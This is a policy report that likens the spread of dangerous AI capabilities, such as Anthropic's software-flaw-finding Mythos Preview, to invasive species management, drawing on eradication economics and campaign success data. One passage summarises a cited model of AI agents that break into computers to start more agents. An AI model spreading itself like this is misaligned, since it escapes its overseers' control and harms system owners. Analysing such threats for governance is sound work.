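# At which stage of its spread each strategy against a dangerous AI capability stops working

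## How spread is divided into stages, and the strategy for each

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI model can do that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. It usually appears first in one laboratory, then in others, and may eventually run on an ordinary home computer. Invasive plants and animals pose a roughly similar problem. A species arrives at one port or garden, and the further it spreads, the fewer remedies remain. People who manage invasive species have about a century of records on when each remedy fails, but it is unclear how much those records can inform decisions about AI.

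In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had to decide what to do with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Only Anthropic held the model, so it still had nearly every option, including deleting the model, locking it away or selling it to anyone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a middle course, with no general release. Eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and fix the flaws first because it would "not be long before such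 capabilities proliferate", the company warned.

A year later, the same company would have fewer options. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumed that other frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) were at most a few months behind and freely downloadable ones less than a year behind, so a ban on one model could only delay the problem. If Anthropic had deleted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the capability might have disappeared for a while, but deleting it in April 2027 would probably only take one product off the market.

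### The invasion curve and its four strategies

Managers of invasive species face a similar problem, which they plot as a single curve, with time on the horizontal axis and both the area infested and the cost of control on the vertical axis. In *The Invasion Curve*, a teaching graphic from the University of Florida's UF/IFAS Center for Aquatic and Invasive Plants, the curve is flat before the species arrives, rises slowly while there are a few small populations, rises steeply as they multiply, and levels off once the species is widespread. Each of these four stages has its own strategy.

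Prevention means stopping the species from arriving. The Asian longhorned beetle kills maples and other hardwood trees. The Invasive Species Centre's *Invasive species and stages of management* estimates that Canada had spent $35.5 million by 2014 on keeping it out, compared with a maple industry worth $494 million.

*Prepare, Respond, and Recover* (Hester and Bland, 2024) defines eradication as eliminating every individual of a species, including seeds, from an area it is unlikely to recolonise. Australia eradicated equine influenza in 2007, during the emergency response, by restricting the movement of horses, vaccinating, and quarantining properties.

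Under containment, managers accept that the species will remain where it is established and try to stop or slow its spread to other places. In the United States, managers slowed the spread of the spongy moth by setting traps near the advancing edge of its population.

The last strategy, protection of targets, defends whatever the invader would harm instead of acting against the invader itself. Invasion managers call this asset-based protection. In the Seychelles, extensive rat control had failed to relieve the pressure on a critically endangered black parrot, so conservationists built nest boxes that rats could not enter. The parrots bred better even though the rats remained.

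Hester and Bland also recognise a strategy between containment and protection, which they call impact reduction. It holds the invader's numbers down over a wide area without trying to limit its range, usually by releasing a natural enemy, as Australia did with a moth that eats prickly pear. The Florida graphic includes this in its final phase. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be getting websites to take down copies of a harmful model, which would reduce the number of copies without eliminating them.

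The curve often includes numbers. The *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020 2030*, from the Australian state of Victoria, lists a return of 100 dollars for every dollar spent on prevention, 25 for eradication, 5 to 10 for containment and 1 to 5 for protection. It labels these figures "indicative only", and that label deserves more weight than the figures. Nobody can use an average return of 25 to 1 to work out whether eradication will succeed against a particular infestation at its current size. The ranking of the strategies is much more reliable than the ratios. A caption from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, states only that eradication becomes less likely and more costly as a species spreads.

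The graphic also makes the strategies look sequential, but in practice they overlap. Hester and Bland describe programmes that contain a species along a barrier zone while eradicating small isolated populations, and sometimes push the barrier back until none of the species remains behind it. Anthropic's plan of April 2026 also combined strategies, with restricted access containing the model while the partners' repairs protected the targets.

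### Five stages for an AI capability

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service. A model has open weights when anyone may download them. Spread is divided into five stages, based on who holds the weights and what machine it takes to run them.

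| Stage | Who holds the weights | Who can use the capability | Who can still cut off use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One developer | The developer | Its own staff | The developer |
| 2. Supervised access | The developer | Outsiders, through the developer's service | The developer, user by user |
| 3. Several developers | Several organisations, each with its own model | Customers of any of them | Each developer for its own model; for all of them, only an agreement or a law |
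| 4. Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone who owns or rents powerful enough hardware | Nobody, though firms that rent out computing power can turn customers away |
| 5. Consumer hardware | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with, typically, one gaming graphics card | Nobody |

The biggest drop in control comes between stages 3 and 4. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The model's training to refuse harmful requests survives the release, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. The analysis also credits open models with benefits, including private use with no data going back to the provider and safety research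 that needs access to the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes that developers decide on release in tiers according to assessed risk, instead of treating openness as a yes-or-no matter of principle. This is a prevention strategy on the invasion curve, since it has to be applied before stage 4.

The step from stage 4 to stage 5 gets less attention. Few private individuals own the hardware to run a very large open model, so most people who want to run one have to rent machines, and the firm renting them out can ask who its customers are. Once a model of the same ability fits on a home computer, users no longer need such a firm. Kembery's Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), argues more broadly that much AI regulation assumes dangerous models will continue to need huge, visible data centres, and that small models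 invalidate this assumption.

A capability can skip stages. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its new language model, LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms, according to *AI governance challenges part 3*, a briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG). LLaMA thus went from roughly stage 2 to stage 4 in days. If a thief stole the weights of an unreleased model and published them, the capability would jump from stage 1 to stage 4, or straight to stage 5 if the model were small enough. A thief who kept the weights private would become a second holder, possibly without anyone else knowing.

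A capability can also move through a stage very quickly. AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen in testing, both in April 2026. That month, Anthropic was reasonably treating Mythos Preview as a stage 2 problem, but the capability was arguably entering stage 3.

### Removing a model and removing a capability

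That last example only makes sense if the stage describes the capability rather than the model. Mythos Preview is a model, and the ability to find and exploit software flaws is a capability that several models can have. Getting rid of a capability therefore takes much more than deleting one model's weights and their copies.

Alpaca shows why. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford made it by further training LLaMA on text that OpenAI's models had produced, for less than $600. Training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the other's abilities is called distillation. The researchers soon took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but CFG notes that the instructions for making it stayed public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Distillation also lets others copy some of a closed model's abilities from its answers without getting its weights, so capabilities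 can spread from stage 2 more easily than it seems.

A downloaded model can also gain abilities after its release. A comment on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta released openly in July 2024. By early 2025, anyone could very cheaply train it to reason at length before answering, using a set of 1,000 worked examples that had not existed at its release. The comment concludes that people should track how much computation went into a model and how well it predicts text, because its present abilities understate what later modification can bring out. Schneier on Security adds that other models can match the leading one's abilities fairly closely when they have more sophisticated harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. An open model that shows no dangerous abilities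 on release day may therefore gain them later.

A capability can also spread through reinvention, when another developer builds it independently. This gets cheaper every year. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every 8.4 months (plausible range 5 to 13). At the central figure, the same result takes a bit more than a third of the computation a year later. According to a projection in the same dissertation that also counts cheaper hardware, the cost of training to a fixed level falls about a thousandfold in five years. These 2024 estimates are very uncertain, but even the slow end of the range would let many more organisations afford a capability that only one could afford at first.

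### What "stops working" can mean

People mean quite different things when they say a strategy against an invader has stopped working, and the difference affects what to do next.

Sometimes a strategy is not technically feasible. For Hester and Bland, feasibility depends on whether searchers can find the species, whether the treatment kills it, and whether anyone can get to the places where it lives. In their worked example, managers of an imaginary pest drop eradication because current methods cannot detect the pest well enough. Recalling open weights from every private disk in the world is also technically infeasible, and a bigger budget would not help.

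In other cases the strategy is possible but would do more harm than it prevents. At stage 3, a government with enough reach, or several acting together, could in principle order every developer with a strong hacking model to switch it off. That would also take away the tool Glasswing's partners were using to repair their software. Whether to order the shutdown depends on estimates of the damage with and without it. Better estimates could change that decision, but they couldn't make a shutdown possible where the copies can't be found.

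Other strategies work only while someone maintains them. Eradication can be finished, but Hester and Bland stress that containment requires control indefinitely. A closed model's safeguards, such as monitoring, account checks and guarding the weights, protect people only while the company keeps them up, and they don't stop a rival from building the same capability. A strategy that will eventually lapse is still useful if defenders use the time it gives them, but it achieves very little if they don't. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models, which it put at 4 to 7 months for hacking in mid-2026, as time for defenders to prepare.

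Hester and Bland recommend that managers assess public consent before any technical question, and they point to Italy, where members of the public strongly opposed a programme to eradicate grey squirrels. A measure that voters or companies will not accept cannot be used for now, even if it would work. Hester and Bland also warn that managers may continue a hopeless eradication because they have already spent so much on it. A new vaccine or a better sensor may make a discarded strategy possible again.

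### Where invasions and AI capabilities line up

The area infested by an invasive species corresponds to the number of independent holders of an AI capability, meaning those who can keep using it whatever anyone else decides. Ten people with the weights on their own machines count as ten holders, while a million customers of one closed model count as one because the developer can cut them all off. Area matters in managing invasive species because managers have to search and treat all of it, and past campaigns succeeded more often against small infestations. The number of holders should matter for a similar reason, since someone has to find each one separately and then persuade or compel them to stop.

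Finding a population corresponds to finding copies of a model. The best biological match is probably a weed with long-lived seeds. Killing the adult plants leaves their seeds in the soil, where those of miconia, an invasive tree, can last 15 years and those of Scotch broom 20 to 25. A copy of the weights on an unplugged drive is just as hard to notice. Livestock diseases are easier to track, partly because Australia and New Zealand keep national databases of farm animals' locations and movements. Nothing comparable exists for downloaded weights, and CFG thinks tracing a model after a leak or release might be practically impossible.

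Reintroduction, when a species arrives again after a campaign has removed it, corresponds to reinvention. Hester and Bland's definition of eradication requires that the species be unlikely to recolonise the area. Deleting every copy of a dangerous model would not meet that standard if other developers were a few months from building their own.

Others have compared AI with invasive species. The closest comparison to this one is in *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, which compares robots abandoned by their owners with the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades. It borrows licences for makers and owners, identity tags, and bounties for hunters from python control, and suggests charging each owner an advance fee that reflects how hard the robot would be to catch. Stone and Stone acknowledge that Florida has not got rid of its pythons. Their comparison suits robots well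 because a robot, unlike a copied file, is in one place at a time and can carry a tag. They also cite two short essays, by Sean McDonald (2024) and P. A. Martin Börjesson (2025), whose titles call AI an invasive species.

More mathematical work borrows from ecology for other purposes. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' population and ecosystem models. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model AI agents that break into computers in order to start more agents. Let N be the number of agents, p(N) the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and μ the share of agents that the population loses in each period of length τ. Then

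τ · dN/dt = N · (κ · p(N) − μ)

and the population grows only when p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Suppose it loses a tenth of its members per period and a success adds two for each existing one. The break-even chance is then 5%. Because agents that work together succeed more often in larger groups, a small group can die out while a large group of equally able agents takes off, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. For someone trying to eradicate a species this is good news, since pushing it below the threshold is enough. But the model counts running agents. The spread of a capability offers no such help, because a single surviving copy of the weights is enough to start again.

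None of these works applies the measured success rates of eradication campaigns to AI capabilities, so the comparison here is an analogy. A piece in Undark (2025) on the language of invasion biology warns that analogies lose their scientific value when stretched too far. This one can still be tested, because it predicts that the chance of removing a capability falls steeply as the number of independent holders rises, much as the chance of eradicating a species falls with the area it has infested.

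## Economic models of when eradication should give way to containment

Eradicating an invasive species gets more expensive as it spreads, so beyond a certain size of infestation a manager does better to slow the spread instead, and beyond some larger size, to leave it alone. Sharov and Liebhold (1998), in *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, built a model for finding those two sizes, and later researchers have kept its basic form.

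### Choosing how fast the front may move

Sharov and Liebhold model an invasion as a front advancing across suitable habitat. Managers work in a barrier zone, a band that moves with the front, and choose a target speed for the front. Choosing the pest's natural speed means doing nothing. A lower speed slows the spread, zero stops it, and a negative speed makes the front retreat until the species is gone. A lower target prevents more damage but costs more.

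The costs and the damage fall in different years, so economists convert both to present value. At a discount rate of 5%, $105 next year counts as $100 today. The best target speed maximizes the present value of the damage prevented minus the present value of the cost of preventing it.

*Bioeconomics of Managing the Spread of Exotic Pest Species with Barrier Zones* (Sharov, 2004), a later paper with the same title, gives a rule for an endless strip of habitat. Managers should keep lowering the target rate of spread until the cost of reducing it by one more kilometre a year equals the yearly damage per kilometre divided by the discount rate. If a pest does $1m of damage per kilometre per year for ever, losing one kilometre costs $20m in present value at a 5% discount rate. Slowing the front by one kilometre a year saves one kilometre every year, so it is worth up to $20m a year.

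Because real habitat is finite, net benefit may have one peak at a negative speed of spread (eradication) and another at a modest positive speed (slowing), with worse options in between. Managers have to calculate both peaks and choose the higher. Sharov and Liebhold found that the best choice moves from eradication to slowing to doing nothing as the occupied area grows, the damage per unit area falls, or the discount rate rises.

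Sharov and Liebhold found that holding the front still, which is what most people would understand by containment, is not optimal unless there is a natural barrier to spread. The rule for the endless strip suggests why. The cost of control changes smoothly as the front's speed passes through zero, so if the damage is just enough to justify stopping the front, slightly more would justify pushing it back and slightly less would justify letting it creep forward. Stopping is therefore best only at one exact ratio of damage to discount rate, which a real pest would match only by chance. A strait or a mountain range changes this because the front is much cheaper to hold there than a kilometre to either side.

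### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how the choice changes. A pest is spreading along a 600 km strip at 20 km a year. It does $1m of damage a year, forever, in each kilometre it occupies, and the discount rate is 5%. A barrier zone would halve the pest's speed and cost $40m a year until the strip is full. Clearing the pest is immediate and permanent, and costs $40m per occupied kilometre.

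Let d be the yearly damage per kilometre, r the discount rate, v the speed of the front and L the length still uninvaded. The damage from further spread then has a present value of

(d/r) · (v/r) · (1 − e^(−rL/v))

The first term is the cost of losing one kilometre permanently. The second is the present value of the kilometres lost each year if the strip never ended, and the bracket corrects for the strip's finite length.

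With 50 km occupied, 550 km remain. If nobody acts, further spread costs $5,977m. A barrier that slows the front to 10 km a year reduces that to $3,744m, a saving of $2,233m. The barrier itself costs $749m over the 55 years it is needed. Eradication prevents all further spread and also ends $1,000m of damage on the land already occupied, but clearing that land costs $2,000m.

| Already occupied | Cost of further spread if nobody acts | Net gain from eradication | Net gain from slowing |
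|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | $5,977m | $4,977m | $1,484m |
| 400 km | $3,148m | −$4,852m | $114m |
| 580 km | $390m | −$11,210m | −$67m |

Slowing the spread becomes more profitable than eradication at about 206 km and stops being profitable at about 438 km. Eradication would still be profitable up to about 238 km, but beyond 206 km it would be less profitable than slowing.

The second changeover depends heavily on the price of the barrier. If the barrier costs $40m a year, slowing the spread is worthwhile only when at least 162 km of land remains uninvaded. At $20m a year, the minimum falls to 80 km. This is consistent with Sharov and Liebhold's finding that slowing can pay even when a relatively small area remains uninfested.

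The discount rate matters as much as the size of the infestation. With 50 km occupied, raising the rate from 5% to 10% makes slowing the spread better than eradication, with a net benefit of $478m compared with $372m. At about 25%, slowing only breaks even. Higher damage favours eradication. With 200 km occupied, eradication is best at $1m of damage per kilometre, slowing is best at $0.9m, and neither is worth its cost below about $0.43m.

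The example leaves out stopping the front. With 50 km occupied, stopping would be better than eradication only if it cost less than $50m a year, because that cost would continue forever. With 400 km occupied, stopping would be better than slowing if it cost less than about $152m a year, nearly four times the cost of halving the front's speed. Sharov and Liebhold's result against stopping therefore depends on it being expensive to eliminate the last few kilometres per year of the front's speed.

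### What the pest's biology does to the cost

Sharov and Liebhold took the cost of each target speed as given. Lampert (2024), in *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species*, calculated it from the pest's reproduction and movement, and looked for the cheapest way to distribute treatment along the front. In his model of the spongy moth in North America, holding the front to 220 metres a year while keeping its natural shape cost about $278,000 a year for each kilometre of its width. The cheapest distribution of treatment held it to the same speed for about $56,000.

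Lampert also calculated the best target speed for the moth's front, which advances about 12 km a year if untreated. He used an estimate from earlier research that each 1 km a year taken off the speed brings a benefit of $16,000 a year per kilometre of front. Depending on one uncertain biological quantity, the best policy was to slow the advance to 9.6 km a year, to slow it to 4.8 km a year, or to make the front retreat by 2.4 km a year.

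The uncertain quantity is the moth's Allee threshold, the density below which the population dies out on its own. Sparse spongy moth populations die out because males have trouble finding females. If each mated female leaves two daughters on average, the population shrinks when fewer than half the females find a mate. Lampert uses estimates of 2 to 4 egg masses per hectare for the threshold, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 in a full population. So a campaign that removes between 99.6% and 99.9% of the moths can leave the rest to die out.

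The last few individuals in a population are often expensive to eliminate. In *The role of barrier zones in controlling invasive species*, White and Hastings quote an earlier warning that eliminating the last 1 to 10% of a population may cost as much as eliminating all the rest. Suckling and Tobin point out that managers avoid this expense when the population has an Allee threshold, a size below which it tends to die out on its own.

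Managers can sometimes raise the threshold or create one, as *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions* (Tobin, Berec and Liebhold, 2011) recommends. To control the spongy moth, managers scatter flakes that smell like females, so that males spend the mating season chasing the flakes. To control the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae feed on living animals, they release sterile males. *A mathematical model for the efficient control of the New World screwworm* (Reyes and Barrio, 2026) estimates that the fly's natural threshold is well below one infected animal, so practically any outbreak grows. Releasing enough sterile males raises the threshold above the existing population, which then collapses.

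In *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*, Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) simulated scent decoys for stoats on a New Zealand island of 208 square kilometres, where trapping had left 6 to 12 animals. Even under the best conditions, the decoys raised the chance of eradication only modestly, because stoats travel far and are good at finding each other.

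How easily managers can find a pest also matters. Some plants are so visible that a dollar removes as many of them when they are rare as when they are common. With other pests, a dollar removes a fixed share of those present, so it removes fewer as they become rarer. In Lampert's general model, which has no Allee threshold, the cost of stopping the front rises towards infinity as a pest approaches this second case. Crayfish come fairly close to it. They hide in burrows, and even intensive trapping rarely eradicates them, according to *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*.

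### Barriers that leak

A smooth front is a simplification, because many species also make occasional long jumps and found colonies far ahead of the main population. These colonies grow and merge, which speeds up the invasion considerably. *Exploiting the Achilles heels of pest invasions* (Liebhold and Tobin, 2010) therefore advises managers to concentrate on finding and eradicating them. An Allee effect also helps, because a few individuals landing far from the rest are likely to be below the threshold, as the review *The spread of non‐native species* notes.

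A barrier may achieve very little against a pest that spreads mainly by long jumps. Reyes and Barrio simulated a screwworm outbreak on Mexico's border with Guatemala. When managers in the simulation released sterile males only in a 24 km band beyond the outbreak, the flies got through in 3 to 5 weeks and then spread across the whole state of Chiapas. When managers released them at the source and for about 120 km around it, the flies died out in 47 weeks. The model only roughly matched the municipalities that the real outbreak reached. It fit best when flies spread mainly by long jumps, which Reyes and Barrio suspect were caused by trucks carrying infested cattle.

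White and Hastings tested barriers on live flour beetles. They put 75 beetles in the first of six connected boxes and let them breed and move for four generations, removing beetles from zones of different widths. They repeated each treatment 12 times. Wider barriers generally worked better than removing a larger share of the beetles from a narrow one. But under every treatment, at least one replicate had beetles in the last box and at least one had none. Results varied most under the weakest treatments. A manager in the field sees only one invasion, so they could easily mistake good luck for a policy that works.

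### Containment after a failed eradication

Many management plans call for containment if eradication fails. In 2000, Australia published plans for its 20 worst weeds, and all but two of the plans mentioned containment. Reviewers added it to the remaining two in 2012. In *Managing breaches of containment and eradication of invasive plant populations*, Fletcher, Westcott and colleagues (2015) examined when this fallback makes economic sense and found that it often doesn't.

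They picture a weed growing in a circle, with a buffer around it where its seeds land. To eradicate the weed, managers treat the circle and the buffer until the last buried seed is dead. To contain it, they treat only the buffer, but for ever. The two cost the same when the circle has the radius

R* = b / ((1 + r)^(s/2) − 1)

where b is the width of the buffer, s the number of years that seeds survive, and r the discount rate. Below R* eradication is cheaper, and above it containment is. For a buffer of 100 metres, seeds that last 5 years and a rate of 5%, R* comes to about 770 metres. If the seeds last 20 years it drops to about 160 metres, because eradication takes so much longer.

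Fletcher and colleagues then considered six ways an eradication programme can be breached. Containment became a sensible fallback in three, all involving plants that had set seed in the buffer or just outside it. Such a breach enlarges the circle, but it can push the circle past R* only if the two strategies cost about the same beforehand.

The other three breaches don't favour switching to containment. A plant that sets seed inside the circle prolongs eradication without enlarging the infestation. Seeds that travel further than expected widen the buffer, which strengthens the case for eradication because containment has to treat the buffer forever. A distant new colony needs its own eradication under either strategy. This assumes a single breach in an otherwise sound programme, and repeated failures could change the conclusion.

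Likewise, the theft of an AI model's weights doesn't by itself mean the developer should settle for slowing their spread. If the thief has made only one copy, on a server that investigators have located, that copy is like the distant colony and is worth trying to eliminate. If strangers are already passing copies around, the theft is more like growth in the main infestation.

### Which of the inputs exist for AI

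To use Sharov and Liebhold's model, a manager needs the speed of spread, the cost of slowing it, the cost of clearing, the damage and a discount rate.

Speed is the easiest to estimate for AI, since testers can measure how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking.

A developer can also work out part of the cost of slowing, such as the staff and software needed to check customers and watch for misuse. The larger part is probably the good that people would have done with the capability. The pest models have no such term because spongy moths aren't useful to people. For a model that finds software flaws, this term could be the largest in the calculation, and it may even be positive for some users and negative for others.

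The cost of eradication is known only while a single developer has the weights. Deleting them is then technically trivial, and the cost is the income and repairs the model would have produced. Once the weights are open, nobody can estimate the cost of finding every copy. Fletcher and colleagues' formula also breaks down at that point. Copies on idle drives are like long-lived seeds, which favours containment, but a file can travel anywhere in seconds, so the buffer would have to cover the whole world. Containment is cheaper in their model because managers can skip the infested circle, and that saving is worth nothing if they have to search everywhere else forever.

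The pest model's weakest input is damage, which it assumes is the same every year for each occupied kilometre. That assumption is questionable even for invasive species, which often cause little visible damage for a long time before the costs rise abruptly, according to *Projecting future damage costs of non‐native species*. With AI, harm depends much more on who has the capability than on how many do, so one competent criminal group could add far more harm than another thousand hobbyists. Without a defensible figure for damage, the model can rank the strategies under stated assumptions, but it can't give the size at which to switch from eradication to containment.

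Analysts choose the discount rate rather than measure it. Their choice can determine whether it is better to eradicate or contain a pest that takes 30 years to fill its range, but it matters much less over a few months.

### When spread takes months

Suppose the front in the worked example moved at 1,200 km a year and would cross the whole strip in six months. With 50 km occupied and the other figures unchanged, eradication would net about $9,875m, roughly twice as much as before. Halving the speed would net only about $87m, down from $1,484m, because it would postpone the damage by months instead of decades. Faster spread therefore strengthens the case for early eradication and weakens the case for only slowing the front, as long as eradication lasts.

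Reinvention may undo the eradication of an AI capability. Suppose the 50 km infestation reappears six months after managers clear it, and nobody clears it again. They have spent $2,000m to postpone a total loss of $11,875m by six months. The delay is worth about $293m, close to the harm on a full strip over the same period. At a discount rate of 10% it would be worth about $287m, so the rate hardly matters. To pay for itself, the clearing would have to last about 3.7 years. But if it cost only $200m, it would be worth doing even for six months. Withdrawing a model that only one developer has could well be cheap enough for that.

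The number of holders causes a separate problem. When managers thin out a pest in one place, fewer of its offspring reach the next, but deleting the weights from one computer does nothing to the copies on others. If investigators had a 99% chance of finding and deleting any given copy, and nobody made new ones in the meantime, they would delete every copy about 90% of the time with 10 holders, 37% of the time with 100, and about once in 23,000 attempts with 1,000. Removing most copies might still deter casual users.

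So once other developers are close behind, delay is the main thing a manager can buy. In the fast-moving example, a six-month delay is worth $293m by itself. If defenders use that time for repairs they would not otherwise have made, and those repairs permanently cut the harm by a fifth, they add about $2,300m. The $2,000m clearing would then be worth paying for, even though the infestation came back within the year.

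## Success rates and costs of past eradication campaigns

Many eradication campaigns fail, although the models in the last section assume that a manager who pays for eradication gets it. Since 2002, researchers have assembled collections of past campaigns to find out why campaigns fail. In all the main collections, campaigns against small infestations succeeded more often than those against large ones. The findings are much less consistent on how quickly the chance of success falls as an infestation grows, or on whether starting early helps.

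### Californian weeds

In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's *Turning the tide* (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn examined 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's Department of Food and Agriculture tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. After the first treatment, crews went back repeatedly to look for regrowth and seedlings. The department counted a weed as eradicated once crews found no plants at the site for three consecutive years.

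| Area infested at the start | Eradicated | Still under way | Share eradicated | Average hours, eradicated | Average hours so far, still under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | 87% | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 43% | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 36% | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 23% | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | 0% | none | 42,751 |

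Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that professionals can usually eradicate a weed from less than one hectare (a square 100 metres on a side). They put the success rate at about a third between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter between 101 and 1,000. Above 1,000 hectares, they thought success very unlikely with realistic resources. The often-repeated one-hectare rule rests mostly on tiny patches. Of the 16 successes below one hectare, 13 were on less than a tenth of a hectare (about four tennis courts). Between a tenth of a hectare and one hectare, only three of seven campaigns had eradicated the weed.

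An hour of work cost about $96, including pay, transport, herbicide and equipment. At that rate, the smallest infestations cost about $6,000 each to eradicate, and those of 1.1 to 100 hectares cost about $144,000 each. The four largest had already cost about $4.1m each on average, and none had been eradicated.

For the three successes above 100 hectares, the table gives the whole area over which the weed was scattered, which crews had to search. They treated only 0.49, 0.20 and 0.92 hectares. These cases show that crews can find a few plants in a large landscape, but not that they can clear one full of weeds.

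Extra effort doesn't explain the successes either. In every size class with any successes, the unfinished projects had taken more hours on average than the finished ones, and in the class from 101 to 1,000 hectares they had taken nine times as many. Presumably the finished projects were easier in ways that area doesn't measure.

The 1,000-hectare limit is also not absolute. Rejmánek and Pitcairn mention an Australian campaign that had almost removed a weed called kochia from 3,277 hectares in eight years. It took 15,536 hours of work, fewer than California had spent on the average infestation of 101 to 1,000 hectares that it had not yet eradicated.

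### Plant pests and diseases around the world

*When are eradication campaigns successful* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) covers 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases in 26 countries. It tests four popular explanations of success: a quick start, a small infestation, good preparation and knowledge of the species, and an island location. Of the campaigns, 49% succeeded, and only the extent of the infestation had a statistically significant effect.

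Few campaigns had recorded their area precisely, so Pluess and colleagues sorted them into four classes. A local infestation was one small, isolated outbreak. A regional one had up to ten outbreaks, a national one usually had more than ten, and an international one involved several countries or states. Because these classes mostly count separate outbreaks, they correspond more closely than hectares to the number of independent holders of an AI capability. Size was not decisive, since 32% of the national campaigns succeeded.

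Starting quickly had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter. Authorities began 74% of the campaigns within a year, so there were few slow ones for comparison. The confidence interval for reaction time was also wide enough to include an effect as large as the one estimated for extent. Pluess and colleagues suspect that how thoroughly authorities carry out a plan matters more than how soon they start.

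Speed did matter in a later analysis by much the same team. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) enlarged the collection to 173 campaigns against 94 species, and 50.9% of the campaigns succeeded. The analysis used classification trees, in which a program picks whichever of 29 campaign characteristics best separates successes from failures, then repeats the search within each of the two groups. This method can detect a factor that matters only in certain circumstances.

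Greenhouse campaigns succeeded most often, at 91.7%. Pluess and colleagues then made the program start with factors that managers can influence, and it split the campaigns by infestation size at 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres). Of the campaigns against infestations below that size, 66.7% succeeded, compared with 32.5% of those against larger ones. For the larger infestations, 46.6% of campaigns succeeded if they began within 11 months of someone noticing the problem, compared with 15.2% of those that began later.

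The success rate for smaller infestations was nearly 90% when authorities banned the movement of material that might carry the pest. Without a ban, it still exceeded 80% in man-made habitats such as farms and gardens. In natural habitats, for species that had not escaped from cultivation, it was 59.3% in the Americas and only 11.5% in Europe and Australasia. The success rate for a small infestation could therefore be lower than the average for large ones, depending on where it occurred.

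The figure of 4,905 hectares is much less precise than it looks. Another sample of campaigns might well have produced a split at 2,000 or 10,000 hectares. Area was missing for 73 of the 173 campaigns, so the program used related characteristics to assign those to one side or the other. When Pluess and colleagues tested the tree on campaigns held back from the fitting, it correctly identified about two thirds of the successes and a slightly smaller share of the failures, compared with the half of each expected from guessing.

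In a separate calculation that averaged out the other factors, campaigns were likely to succeed if they started within about four years of the pest's arrival or detection, and unlikely to if they started later. For invasions more than 50 years old, the starting date made no difference. The gap between 11 months and four years is another reason to trust the direction of these results more than the numbers.

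### Insects, and how easily people can find them

The largest collection of past campaigns covers insects and their relatives. In *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013) analysed 672 programmes against 130 species in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. They built a public database, the Global Eradication and Response Database (GERDA), so that managers could add later campaigns. They classed 395 programmes as successes and 110 as failures, and the other 167 were still running or had an unknown outcome.

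Success was less likely over larger areas here too, but the decline was gradual. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by a factor of 1.3 for each tenfold increase in area. A campaign with an 80% chance of success on one square kilometre would have about a 58% chance on 10,000 square kilometres.

How easily people could detect the insect mattered far more than the area it had spread over. The odds of success were 8.1 times higher for easily detected species, generally those for which managers have a sensitive tool, such as a trap baited with the insect's own scent. By these estimates, an easily detected insect spread over 10,000 square kilometres is a better target than a well-hidden one on a single square kilometre. The estimated effects of area and detectability are both uncertain enough that the comparison could go the other way, but area is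 clearly not the only factor.

Other results in the database fit this explanation. About 87% of programmes against flies and 86% of those against moths succeeded, compared with 59% of those against beetles. Managers have specific lures, sterile males or targeted biological sprays for many flies and moths, but against beetles they more often have to remove the host plants. Insects that feed under bark or inside wood were the hardest to eradicate. The result for detection methods is less certain. Programmes that used targeted traps did much better than those that relied on searching plants and habitats, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Tobin and colleagues left out the two most common targets, the spongy moth and the Mediterranean fruit fly.

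Plants show a similar pattern. *Elimination of plants at the site scale*, a summary from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization, describes a 2014 study by Dodd and colleagues of what determines whether managers can clear a plant from one site. The size of the infestation and the lifespan of the seeds affected the outcome, as did how long the plant stays detectable, how far searchers have to look and how often they check.

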